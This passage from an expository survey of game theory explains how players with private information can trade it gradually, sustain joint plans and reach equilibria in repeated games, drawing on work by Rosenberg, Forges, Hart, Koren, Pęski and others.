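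From the second round on, the exchange stops as soon as the player whose turn it is to reveal something makes their best guess. After that, both players guess using what they already know. In this example, Ann averages 0.941 per round and Bob 0.947. The exchange goes beyond the third round in fewer than one game in a hundred, but it depends on the possibility of continuing. If the players knew that the fourth round would be the last, Ann would always make her best guess in the third, so that guess would tell Bob nothing. Bob would then get nothing in return for revealing information in the second round, so he would reveal nothing, and Ann would have no reason to start.

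Most of the information can change hands early because the points a player loses by disclosing something do not depend on how much it reveals. Ann loses 1/3 of a point by first guessing tails. She loses the same amount whether she guesses tails only when Bob's coin shows tails, which would tell him the truth, or nearly as often when it shows heads, which would tell him little. The more her guesses depend on his coin, the more he learns. Her loss from a bad guess depends on what she knows about her own coin, and it grows as she learns more.

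Rosenberg and colleagues' main theorem is that as players become more patient, the equilibrium payoffs come to fill the whole range from what a player can earn alone to what she could earn with the other's information. In the coin game, each player can average anything between 2/3 and 1, whatever the other gets. For example, Ann could average 0.7 and Bob 0.98. The players can reach lower payoffs by revealing less or by waiting before they start.

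The theorem shows that a swap is possible, but it does not predict one, because always guessing heads is also an equilibrium. The swap also requires the players to randomise with exactly the right probabilities, even though each is indifferent between the guesses at that point. When only one side has private information, patient players do not need an open-ended exchange. Marcin Pęski's *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (2008) shows that equilibria with finitely many rounds of revelation can approximate all equilibrium payoffs.

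### Players who know something about their own coin

Ann's compensation depends on how much she loses from a bad guess, and Bob can calculate this only if he knows what she believes about her coin. If she has a private hint about it, the players in the construction begin by reporting their hints, encoded in their first few guesses. Ann could be tempted to lie, so each player must then spend a while making the guesses that would be best if their reported hint were true. If her hint makes heads 2/3 likely and she reports the opposite, she has to keep guessing tails and is right one third of the time instead of two thirds.

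This does not deter a player whose hint leaves her exactly undecided, because any sequence of guesses is right half the time on average. For this case, Bob sends a message that usually carries no information but occasionally reveals Ann's coin almost for certain. If she has said she is undecided, she must then guess heads in four of the next eight rounds. If she has said she leans towards heads, she must guess heads in six of them if the message indicates heads and in seven if it indicates tails. Under this plan, both kinds of player expect more correct guesses if they are honest. A player who gives heads a probability of 2/3 expects about 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 1 = 4.33 if she says she leans towards heads and 4 if she claims to be undecided. An undecided player expects 4 if she tells the truth and 3.5 if she claims to lean towards heads.

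Ann's report does not affect what she learns from Bob's messages, and the compensation at the end is too small to be worth lying for. If she departs from the required guesses, Bob stops informing her. The method works as long as the hints arrive before the exchange starts. If Ann keeps getting new hints about her own coin, Bob no longer knows how much she loses from a bad guess, and the method fails.

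### Information that is worth nothing

The theorem requires that each player's information is valuable to the other, and accurate information can fail this test. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Ann's coin lands heads with probability 3/4, and Bob has a signal about it that is right with probability 2/3. If his signal says heads, the probability of heads becomes

(3/4 × 2/3) / (3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3) = 6/7,

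and if it says tails, the probability becomes

(3/4 × 1/3) / (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3) = 3/5.

Ann should guess heads whether the signal reports heads or tails, so she is right three times in four with or without it. She would not make even one guess that lowers her payoff to learn it. If the signal were right 80% of the time, a report of tails would lower the probability of heads to 0.43 and change her guess, so the signal would be worth having.

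Ann's information can also be worthless to Bob only some of the time. Suppose that half the time Bob's evidence about his own coin is so strong that nothing Ann knows could change his guess. He won't give her information in exchange for hers in those cases, so she can average at most 5/6, even if she is very patient. Players can find out whether a swap is worthwhile by making their best guess in the first round and changing it in the second if they want to trade.

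### When the coins are related

So far, each player's coin has been independent of the other's. If the coins are related, Bob may learn something about his coin from Ann's guess about hers, even if she doesn't intend it. In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Bob sees Ann's coin, and Ann sees a card that is either red or blue.

| Probability | Ann's card | Ann's coin | Bob's coin |
|---|---|---|---|
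| 1/6 | Red | Heads | Heads |
| 1/3 | Red | Tails | Heads |
| 1/3 | Blue | Heads | Heads |
| 1/6 | Blue | Tails | Tails |

If both simply make their best guesses, Bob starts with heads, and Ann reveals her card by guessing tails if it is red and heads if it is blue. If she guesses tails, Bob knows his coin shows heads and keeps guessing heads, so she learns nothing. If she guesses heads, he thinks his coin matches hers, so his next guess reveals how her coin landed.

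If Ann has a red card, she therefore has a reason to guess heads in the first round. She loses 1/3 of a point once, but she then learns her coin and is right in every round from the third on. If her coin shows tails, Bob is worse off, because he starts guessing tails when his own coin shows heads. Always making one's best guess is an equilibrium when the coins are independent, but not here, because Ann can gain by misleading Bob about his own coin. The lowest equilibrium payoffs and the amount the players can exchange are then unclear. Rosenberg and colleagues report only preliminary calculations, which suggest that some equilibria with exchange exist.

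### Paying for a project in instalments

Partners who pay for a shared project face a similar problem, since each wants the other to pay next. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, study two partners who take turns making nonrefundable contributions until the project is complete. The game has a unique equilibrium path, on which the partners may fail to complete a project worth more than it costs. The outcome would be efficient if they could instead make pledges that fall due only when the pledges cover the whole cost. Marx and Matthews (2000) show that partners can come close to completing a project through many small contributions if they are patient, have similar preferences and have enough time.

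In a joint project, each partner's cost is proportional to their contribution, so the rewards that later contributions can bring limit how much each partner will risk at one time. In the coin game, Ann can reveal nearly everything with one guess while losing only a bounded amount, so patient players lose almost nothing through delay. Money paid into a project also only accumulates, whereas a player's belief can swing from near certainty of heads to near certainty of tails.

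### Rivals looking for the same truth

Ann loses nothing when Bob guesses correctly, but in *Quid pro quo*, Blume and Park (2022) ask whether people will share information when they compete to find the same answer. Two journalists want to identify the factory that polluted a river. Each has a list of suspects, and exactly one factory is on both lists. They can show each other names from their lists but cannot fake them. Suppose a journalist's payoff is 10 for getting the scoop, −4 if the other journalist gets it, and −30 for a false accusation, which is bad enough to rule out guessing.

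If each player has two suspects, one player will show her rival a name without expecting anything in return. Half the time it is the guilty factory, so her rival recognises it and publishes, and she loses 4. Otherwise he says nothing, and she infers that her other suspect is guilty and gets 10. Ignoring the short delay, she gains 3 on average. Blume and Park call this the screening motive.

If he has three suspects and she has two, there is an equilibrium in which he shows a name first and she shows nothing until he does. The name he shows is the guilty factory a third of the time. If she does not publish, she shows one of her names, and they continue as before. His expected payoff is (−4 + 10 − 4)/3 = 2/3. He goes first because she will then show a name too.

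The number of rounds needed can grow without limit as the lists get longer, because a journalist will never show more than 5/7 of her remaining names at once. If she shows a share s of them, she loses 4 with probability s and wins at most 10 otherwise. In the equilibrium that Blume and Park construct for lists of similar length, the two journalists soon start taking turns, showing two names each time. Patient rivals always have an equilibrium in which one of them finds the truth.

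Unlike the exchange of coins, the journalists' exchange has a definite end, because the last journalist to show a name learns from her rival's silence. In the coin game, the last player to reveal something gets nothing back. If the journalists can only show names that are not on their lists, they learn nothing from silence, so the screening motive disappears and the exchange collapses. Cheap talk also fails when both have three suspects, because a journalist could name a factory that is not on his list and lead his rival to show two real suspects. Two partners in a shared project would not need small steps if they could make a binding promise to answer each disclosure with another. The journalists would also have to promise not to publish until both had shown their names.

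In *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns* (Dziuda and Gradwohl, 2015), two players show each other evidence to find out whether a joint project would be worthwhile, and some players lose from revealing evidence if no project follows. Depending on the conditions, it can be better to exchange the evidence gradually or all at once. Mao and colleagues consider two spies who do not know whether they work for the same country. Each wants to learn which side the other is on, but also wants an enemy to think they might be friends. If the spies can commit to reporting their signals truthfully, a long, gradual exchange can benefit both.

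### Sharing ideas in the laboratory

Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019), in *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, tested reciprocal sharing with 100 subjects at the University of Texas at Dallas, using a model by Jeremy Stein. In each game, two subjects played competing fund managers. Manager A started with an investment idea and could share it or conceal it. If she shared it, manager B might think of a new idea and face the same choice, and so on. The game had no fixed last round and ended when someone concealed an idea or failed to think of one.

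Concealing the first idea gave A a payoff of 100. Sharing it gave her only 62.5 if B then found no idea or concealed one, but more ideas meant higher payoffs for both. Each manager had a 50% or 90% chance of finding a new idea, and both managers knew both figures. Always sharing and never sharing were both equilibria in every condition.

| Chance of a new idea (A, B) | 90%, 90% | 50%, 90% | 90%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
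|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected payoff from sharing, if both always share | 192 | 140 | 115 | 100 |
| A shared the first idea | 89% | 81% | 63% | 59% |
| A's average estimate that B would share | 77% | 62% | 49% | 56% |
| B shared, if he found an idea | 84% | 76% | 74% | 60% |

Sharing became more common as it became more profitable. Even when it paid no more than concealing, 59% of A managers shared, although they thought B had only a 56% chance of sharing in return. They underestimated how likely B was to share in every condition, most of all when B was less likely than they were to find new ideas.

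A's estimate of B's willingness to share predicted her choice better than B's chance of finding an idea did. A rise of ten percentage points in the estimate went with a rise of 5.6 points in A's probability of sharing, compared with 3.5 points for the same rise in B's chance. The theory predicts that B's chance should matter more whenever it is lower than A's estimate, but the data did not show this. However, Ganglmair and colleagues varied only the chances of finding ideas. The estimates were the subjects' own, and people who like to share may expect others to do the same.

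In the experiment, one refusal could affect later exchanges with other people. Managers whose partner had concealed an idea in an earlier game were about 8 percentage points less likely to share their first idea with a new partner. The experiment does not test whether people can trade a fixed secret in small steps, because each idea was new and a manager could only share it or conceal it.

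## Which outcomes can repeated play sustain when interests only partly conflict?

Ann and Bob could trade what they knew about two coins because each could withhold the next piece of information. In most long relationships, people can also reward and punish each other directly, as when an employer hands out better or worse jobs or an employee refuses to work. Under the folk theorem, patient players with no secrets can sustain any feasible average payoffs in an endless game if each player gets at least what the others could hold them down to, because the others can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. With private information, the agreement must also give each type a reason to be honest.

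### Joint plans

Suppose Ann works for Bob, who gives her one of four jobs each day. She is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only she knows which. Both care only about their long-run average. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, uses these payoffs, with the informed player's first, for a decision that the other player makes once:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
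| Type A | 2, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Type B | 0, 5 | 1, 4 | −1, 3 | 2, 0 |

If Bob knew Ann's type, he would give her job 4 if she were type A and job 1 if she were type B. Either way he would get 5 and she would get 0. Ann would lie about her type, since a type A who passes for a type B gets 2 from job 1. If she reveals nothing, Bob gets 3.5 from job 2 or job 3, and she averages 0 over her two types.

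They can both do better with a joint plan, an idea of Aumann, Maschler and Stearns. Ann first sends a signal, encoded in her first few moves if necessary, that reveals part of what she knows. She and Bob then follow a pattern of moves agreed for that signal, and if either player departs from it, the other punishes that player from then on. Here, Ann uses the same split as in the splitting game, signalling "high" with probability 3/4 if she is type A and 1/4 if she is type B, and otherwise "low". Bob's belief that she is type A becomes 3/4 after "high" and 1/4 after "low". He then alternates between jobs 3 and 4 after "high", and between jobs 1 and 2 after "low".

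Type A averages (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 after "high" and (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2 after "low". Type B also averages 1/2 after either signal, so neither type has a reason to change the probabilities. Bob expects 3.75 from each job he uses, and no other job would give him a higher expected payoff at that belief.

In general, let p_s be Bob's belief after signal s and γ_s the agreed pattern, meaning how often each combination of moves occurs. Let Aᵏ(γ_s) be type k's average payoff from the pattern and B(p_s, γ_s) Bob's expected average. Renault gives three conditions for a joint plan to be an equilibrium:

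- Bob gets at least what Ann could hold him to. In symbols, B(p_s, γ_s) ≥ vex v(p_s) for every signal s, where v(q) is the most Bob can secure at belief q against an Ann who works against him without using her information.
- Each type of Ann gets the same payoff φᵏ from every signal it sends, and no other signal would pay it more. So Aᵏ(γ_s) = φᵏ if type k sends s, and Aᵏ(γ_s) ≤ φᵏ if it doesn't.
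- Bob can hold all of Ann's types to these payoffs at once, without knowing which type she is. This requires Σ_k q_k φᵏ ≥ u(q) for every belief q, where u(q) is Ann's non-revealing value if Bob works against her.

Bob can carry out this last punishment by keeping a running average for each state, as he did in the hiding game. In the job example he only needs to alternate between jobs 2 and 3, which holds both types to 0. Ann has to be indifferent between the signals she might send, because she chooses her signal after learning her type and nobody can check it. The prosecutor avoided this requirement by committing to an investigation.

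So far Ann has had no way to punish Bob, so he must always give her a job that is best for him at his current belief. Now suppose she can go on strike on any day, which leaves both of them with 0 for that day. They can then agree that she reveals her type and that Bob always gives a type A job 3 and a type B job 2. Ann gets 1 a day, and lying would get her −1. Bob gets 4 a day. He could get 5 by switching to the job he prefers, but Ann would strike from the next day on and his average would fall to 0. She is willing to strike because his preferred job would also give her 0. The threat of a strike stops Bob from using what Ann tells him against her, so she can reveal her type, and both are better off.

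### Does a joint plan always exist?

As Forges recounts, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found games in which, for some priors, every equilibrium reveals some information. They left open whether a joint plan equilibrium always exists. Sylvain Sorin proved in 1983 that one does if there are two possible states, and Robert Simon, Stanisław Spież and Henryk Toruńczyk proved it in 1995 for any finite number of states.

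The indifference condition is the hard part of the proof. With two states, the proof requires two beliefs, one on either side of the prior, that allow exactly the same payoffs for Ann's two types. With more states, the beliefs must surround the prior in a space of several dimensions. To show that such beliefs exist, Simon and his colleagues proved a topological theorem related to the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which implies that at any moment some pair of opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and air pressure. Both theorems guarantee that different points share the same values without showing where the points are.

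These results assume that only one player has private information and that the players see each other's moves. They extend to imperfect observation if the signals do not depend on the state, but Renault lists the general case as open.

### A lottery that neither player can rig

Two players may want to choose between two agreements at random, perhaps because each prefers a different one. They can do this without an outsider. Each picks one of two moves with equal probability, at the same time:

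| | Bob picks Left | Bob picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Top | Agreement 1 | Agreement 2 |
| Ann picks Bottom | Agreement 2 | Agreement 1 |

If Bob randomises evenly, each agreement has probability 1/2 whichever row Ann picks, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Aumann and Maschler called this a jointly controlled lottery. The couple choosing between opera and football could toss a coin this way by exchanging meaningless messages. Repeating the procedure gives other odds, such as 1/4 from two tosses.

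Ann ignores her type when she takes part, so the lottery doesn't change Bob's belief, but it does change each type's expected payoff. Suppose that in the job example, without strikes, Ann and Bob use an even-odds lottery to choose between job 2 for ever and job 3 for ever. Both types expect 0 before the draw. If the lottery picks job 3, type A expects 1 and type B expects −1, while Bob still thinks the types equally likely. When Ann signals, by contrast, Bob's belief changes but each type's expected payoff stays the same, because she must be indifferent between the signals she uses.

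Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found equilibria that need Ann to signal twice, with a lottery in between. In 1985 Sergiu Hart proved that a pair of payoffs belongs to some equilibrium of the endless game exactly when the players can reach it by alternating between signals and jointly controlled lotteries, possibly without end, so that play settles into equilibria that reveal nothing more. Bob's belief and the players' expected payoffs then form a dimartingale, which means that they are martingales and that at each step either the belief or Ann's payoffs stay fixed.

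Hart's theorem describes the equilibrium payoffs but gives no general way to calculate them. No known algorithm finds them all, according to *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014).

### Conversations with no fixed end

Aumann and Hart devised an example, called the "four frogs", in which the alternation cannot have a deadline. In a game, Ann has an expected payoff for each of her types, but one number is enough to show the pattern. Suppose play can settle only at four points:

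| Ann's payoff | Bob's belief in state A |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 |

The players start with a payoff and a belief of 1/3 each, and then go through four steps:

1. Ann signals. Bob's belief falls to 0 and they stop, or it rises to 2/3.
2. They hold a lottery. Ann's payoff falls to 0 and they stop, or it rises to 2/3.
3. Ann signals again. Bob's belief rises to 1 and they stop, or it falls back to 1/3.
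4. They hold another lottery. Ann's payoff rises to 1 and they stop, or it falls back to 1/3, and they return to the first step.

At each step, the two outcomes are equally likely and average to the point where the step began. In the first step, for example, an Ann in state A always continues, and an Ann in state B stops with probability 3/4. The process lasts two steps on average, and one run in 1,024 lasts more than ten.

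Suppose the players agreed on a last step. Both of its possible end points would have to be among the four points. Since a step changes only the payoff or only the belief, the two end points would also have to share the other number. No two of the four points share a payoff or a belief, so the last step could not move anywhere. The step before it would then be the last, and the same argument would remove that one too. A known last round eliminated the whole exchange between the two players guessing coins in much the same way.

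Françoise Forges built games with this structure, first in 1984. In her 1990 version, the informed player is a job candidate whose type reflects her taste for different tasks, and the other player is an employer. The two only talk, and then the employer makes one decision. The candidate does much better, whatever her type, if the conversation has no deadline. Robert Simon later found a variant in which, before the candidate learns her type, both sides expect to do better with an open-ended conversation than with any conversation of limited length.

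In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) give a general description of the payoffs that two players, one of whom knows more than the other, can reach by talking for as long as they like before they play once. Their dimartingales are the same as in the infinitely repeated game, because early moves there do not affect the long-run average payoff and so work like free messages. The players must be able to speak simultaneously, since otherwise they could not hold a joint lottery. In Forges's examples, the conversation is certain to end eventually, and she notes that nobody has found a game that needs an endless one.

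Suppose Ann and Bob each privately observe a signal before they talk, and the signals are correlated with each other but independent of Ann's type. Forges proved that if only Bob's action matters, a single message from Ann can then achieve any outcome that a long conversation or a trusted mediator could. Without such signals, two people who talk directly cannot always match a mediator, however long they talk. With four or more players, cheap talk alone can replace the mediator.

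### When both players have something to say

When Bob also has a type, both players' beliefs can change in the same round, because Ann's message can change his belief about her and his message can change her belief about him. *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* (Amitai, 1996) extends the theory to this case. Ann's expected payoff after a round depends on both messages, but before she sees Bob's, each of her types must expect the same payoff from every message she uses.

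Suppose Bob sends one of two messages with equal probability. One of Ann's messages gives her a payoff of 2 or 4, depending on which message Bob sends, and the other gives her 5 or 1. Both average 3, so she is willing to send either. Each player's message is both a signal about that player and part of a lottery over the other's payoff.

The number of available messages can affect which equilibrium payoffs are possible. If only one side has private information, two messages are enough, because Ann can replace a choice among eight messages with three successive choices between two. Amitai proved that when both sides have private information, for every number n some equilibrium payoffs require at least n messages. Splitting a long message into parts adds conditions, since both players must be indifferent after each part as well as at the start.

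Correlated types, which complicated the zero-sum theory, are easier to handle in non-zero-sum games. In the example of the two claimants whose strengths tended to match, a weak player gave a probability of 1/6 to a strong rival and 5/6 to a weak one. Amitai's method treats both kinds of rival as equally likely, then multiplies the weak player's payoffs by 1/3 against a strong rival and by 5/3 against a weak one. Her expected payoffs are unchanged, so she behaves the same way. The method does not help in zero-sum games because the rescaled payoffs no longer sum to zero.

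### Telling everything at the start

People often know their own payoffs and are unsure only of the other side's, a case called known own payoffs or private values. In 1992 Gadi Koren proved that if this is true of both players and they care only about their long-run average payoffs, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as one in which both reveal their types completely at the start. Jonathan Shalev proved the corresponding result for games with one informed player.

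Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, explain why the players can reveal everything at the beginning. Beliefs eventually settle, and from then on the players reveal nothing more. Bob might as well learn Ann's type then, because it does not affect what he earns from a given pattern of moves. And since any finite number of rounds leaves long-run average payoffs unchanged, the players can move all the revelation to the beginning. This argument would fail if Bob's payoffs depended directly on Ann's type, which is why the job example without strikes needs partial revelation.

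The players then need an agreement for each pair of types that makes honesty worthwhile. This is hard because a liar learns the other's true type before deciding whether to keep up the lie. Suppose a "normal" person gets 3 if the couple go together to that person's favourite event, 1 if they go together to the other event, and 0 if they separate. A "greedy" person gets 3 at the favourite event and 1 at the other, with or without company. The couple agree that two normal people toss a coin to choose an event to attend together, a normal person joins a greedy one at the greedy person's favourite, and two greedy people each go to their own favourite.

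Let p be the probability that the partner is normal. An honest normal person expects 2p + (1 − p). One who pretends to be greedy gets 3 from a normal partner. If the partner turns out to be greedy, the agreement would leave the liar alone at the favourite event with 0, so the liar drops the pretence. The partner can then punish, but cannot push the liar below 3/4. Honesty is therefore best only if

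2p + (1 − p) ≥ 3p + (3/4)(1 − p),

so p can be at most 1/5. If a liar had to keep up the lie, p could be as high as 1/2.

### Why there may be no equilibrium

In other games, no agreement makes everyone honest. Forges and Salomon show this with an example of two colleagues, at least one of whom should attend a committee each day. If either attends, both get a payoff of 1 that day. A colleague who stays away also keeps free time worth 0.5 a day if she is normal and, say, 21 if she is greedy. Each colleague is normal with probability 0.9.

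A greedy colleague can guarantee herself 21 a day by never attending, and a normal one can guarantee herself 1 by always attending. Any agreement between a greedy and a normal colleague must give each at least this much, which is possible only if the normal one attends alone at least ten days in eleven. So a normal colleague who claims to be greedy gets at least 1.43 a day when the other is normal. If the other is greedy, she can drop the claim and attend, which gives her 1, almost as much as she would have got by being honest.

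Each normal colleague will therefore be honest only if they expect about 1.43 a day when both are normal, or 2.86 between them. But one of them has to attend for the committee to be worth anything, and together they can get at most 2.5. So no equilibrium with full revelation exists, and Koren's theorem then implies that there is no equilibrium at all.

If only one colleague might be greedy, there is an equilibrium in which the other always attends and gets 1, and the colleague with the secret stays away and gets at least 1.5. Shalev's result guarantees an equilibrium whenever only one side has a secret and both know their own payoffs. When both might be greedy, each normal colleague wants the advantage of being thought possibly greedy, but they cannot both have it. Koren had already found a game without an equilibrium, and Forges and Salomon show that such cases are common in games of this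 kind.

### When delay is costly

If players discount the future, an equilibrium always exists, however patient they are. Forges and Salomon construct equilibria for the two colleagues that resemble the wars of attrition described earlier. Two normal colleagues both stay away, getting 0.5 a day each, until one gives in and attends from then on. She then gets 1 a day and the other gets 1.5. If both are equally likely to be greedy, each normal colleague expects 1, and the fight destroys the remaining 0.5 that two of them could have shared. Without discounting, a fight of any finite length would not lower either player's long-run average payoff, so neither would give in first.

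A costly fight can also make new agreements possible when only one side has a secret. Pęski's example is a dispute between a union and a firm that may be normal or strong. With his parameter for the strong firm set at 0.01, the payoffs to the union, a normal firm and a strong firm are:

| | Firm is weak | Firm is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Union is weak | 2, 2, 0.02 | 0, 4, 1.03 |
| Union is tough | 4, 0, 0 | −2, −2, 0.97 |

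Without discounting, a strong firm can secure 0.97 by always being tough, and the union can secure 0. An agreement that gives both at least this much must have the union play weak and the firm play tough in most rounds. A normal firm that imitates the strong one would get at least 3.17 from such an agreement, so it never accepts less. If the firm is normal with probability 0.9, the union can average at most 0.75.

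With discounting, Pęski's formulas allow an equilibrium between very patient players in which the union averages 2.45 and a normal firm only 1. A normal firm concedes at the start with probability 0.91, on terms worth 3 to the union and 1 to itself. If the firm does not concede, the probability the union assigns to its being normal falls to 0.46. Both sides then play tough, each losing 2 a round, and a normal firm concedes at a random time. The longer it waits, the better the terms it can get, up to 3.17, but its losses while waiting cancel the gain, so it is willing to accept 1 at once.

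The difference is larger still if only one firm in a thousand is strong. The union can then average up to 3.99 with discounting but only 0.83 without it. This fits a result that Pęski credits to Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas (2003). If only one player has a secret and one type is almost certain, the payoffs of that type and of the uninformed player can be almost anything that the folk theorem allows when nobody has secrets.

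### What carries over to two informed players

Pęski also asked how many rounds of revelation players need when they discount future payoffs and know their own payoffs. His earlier paper, *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, showed that finitely many are enough when only one player has a secret and that player has two types. His 2014 paper extends this to any finite number of types and to secrets on several sides, and shows how to compute the payoffs step by step. So nothing like the "four frogs" can occur in the games it covers.

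The extension relies on belief-free equilibria, which Johannes Hörner and Stefano Lovo studied in 2009. These remain equilibria whatever the players believe about each other's types. Pęski needs the game to have such equilibria and to allow small changes in their payoffs. Almost all games with one informed player meet this condition, and so do many with several, including common models of competing firms. But Pęski shows that it fails when both the union and the firm may be strong and the strong types' payoffs are close to those in the table. It also fails for the two colleagues. A belief-free equilibrium must work for every prior, so, as Forges and Salomon point out, none can exist if the undiscounted game lacks an equilibrium for even one. When Pęski wrote, there was no general description of the equilibrium payoffs in games like these.

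Even where belief-free equilibria exist, they can miss the best outcomes. In Pęski's example, two firms have high or low costs with equal probability and want only the cheaper one to produce, choosing at random if their costs are equal. They can achieve this by revealing their costs if a high-cost firm earns much more from its own best output than from a low-cost firm's best output. But a high-cost firm that knew its rival had low costs would claim low costs too, to get a half share of the market instead of nothing. It is honest only because it doesn't yet know its rival's costs, so the equilibrium depends on its beliefs.

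Two informed players can also need an endless exchange if each one's payoff depends on what the other knows. This was true of the players in Rosenberg and colleagues' coin-guessing game, who discounted the future but did not know their own payoffs.

### Types that change

Ann can punish Bob by withholding information if her type keeps changing, whereas she has nothing left to withhold once she has revealed a permanent type. In the job example without strikes, suppose that chance redraws her type every day, with equal odds. She reports it each morning, and Bob gives her job 3 if she reports A and job 2 if she reports B. Ann gets 1 a day and would get less by lying, while Bob gets 4. If he used her report to give her the job he prefers, he would get 5 that day, but she would stop reporting and he would average 3.5 a day from then on. He therefore keeps the agreement if he values a payoff tomorrow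 at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff today.

In 2013, Jérôme Renault, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille characterised the equilibrium payoffs of a class of such games in which the informed player watches a state that changes at random and only the uninformed player's actions affect payoffs. Gensbittel and Renault's convergence theorem allows changing states on both sides, but covers only zero-sum games. Pęski suggests that his argument for players with known payoffs may extend to types that change slowly.
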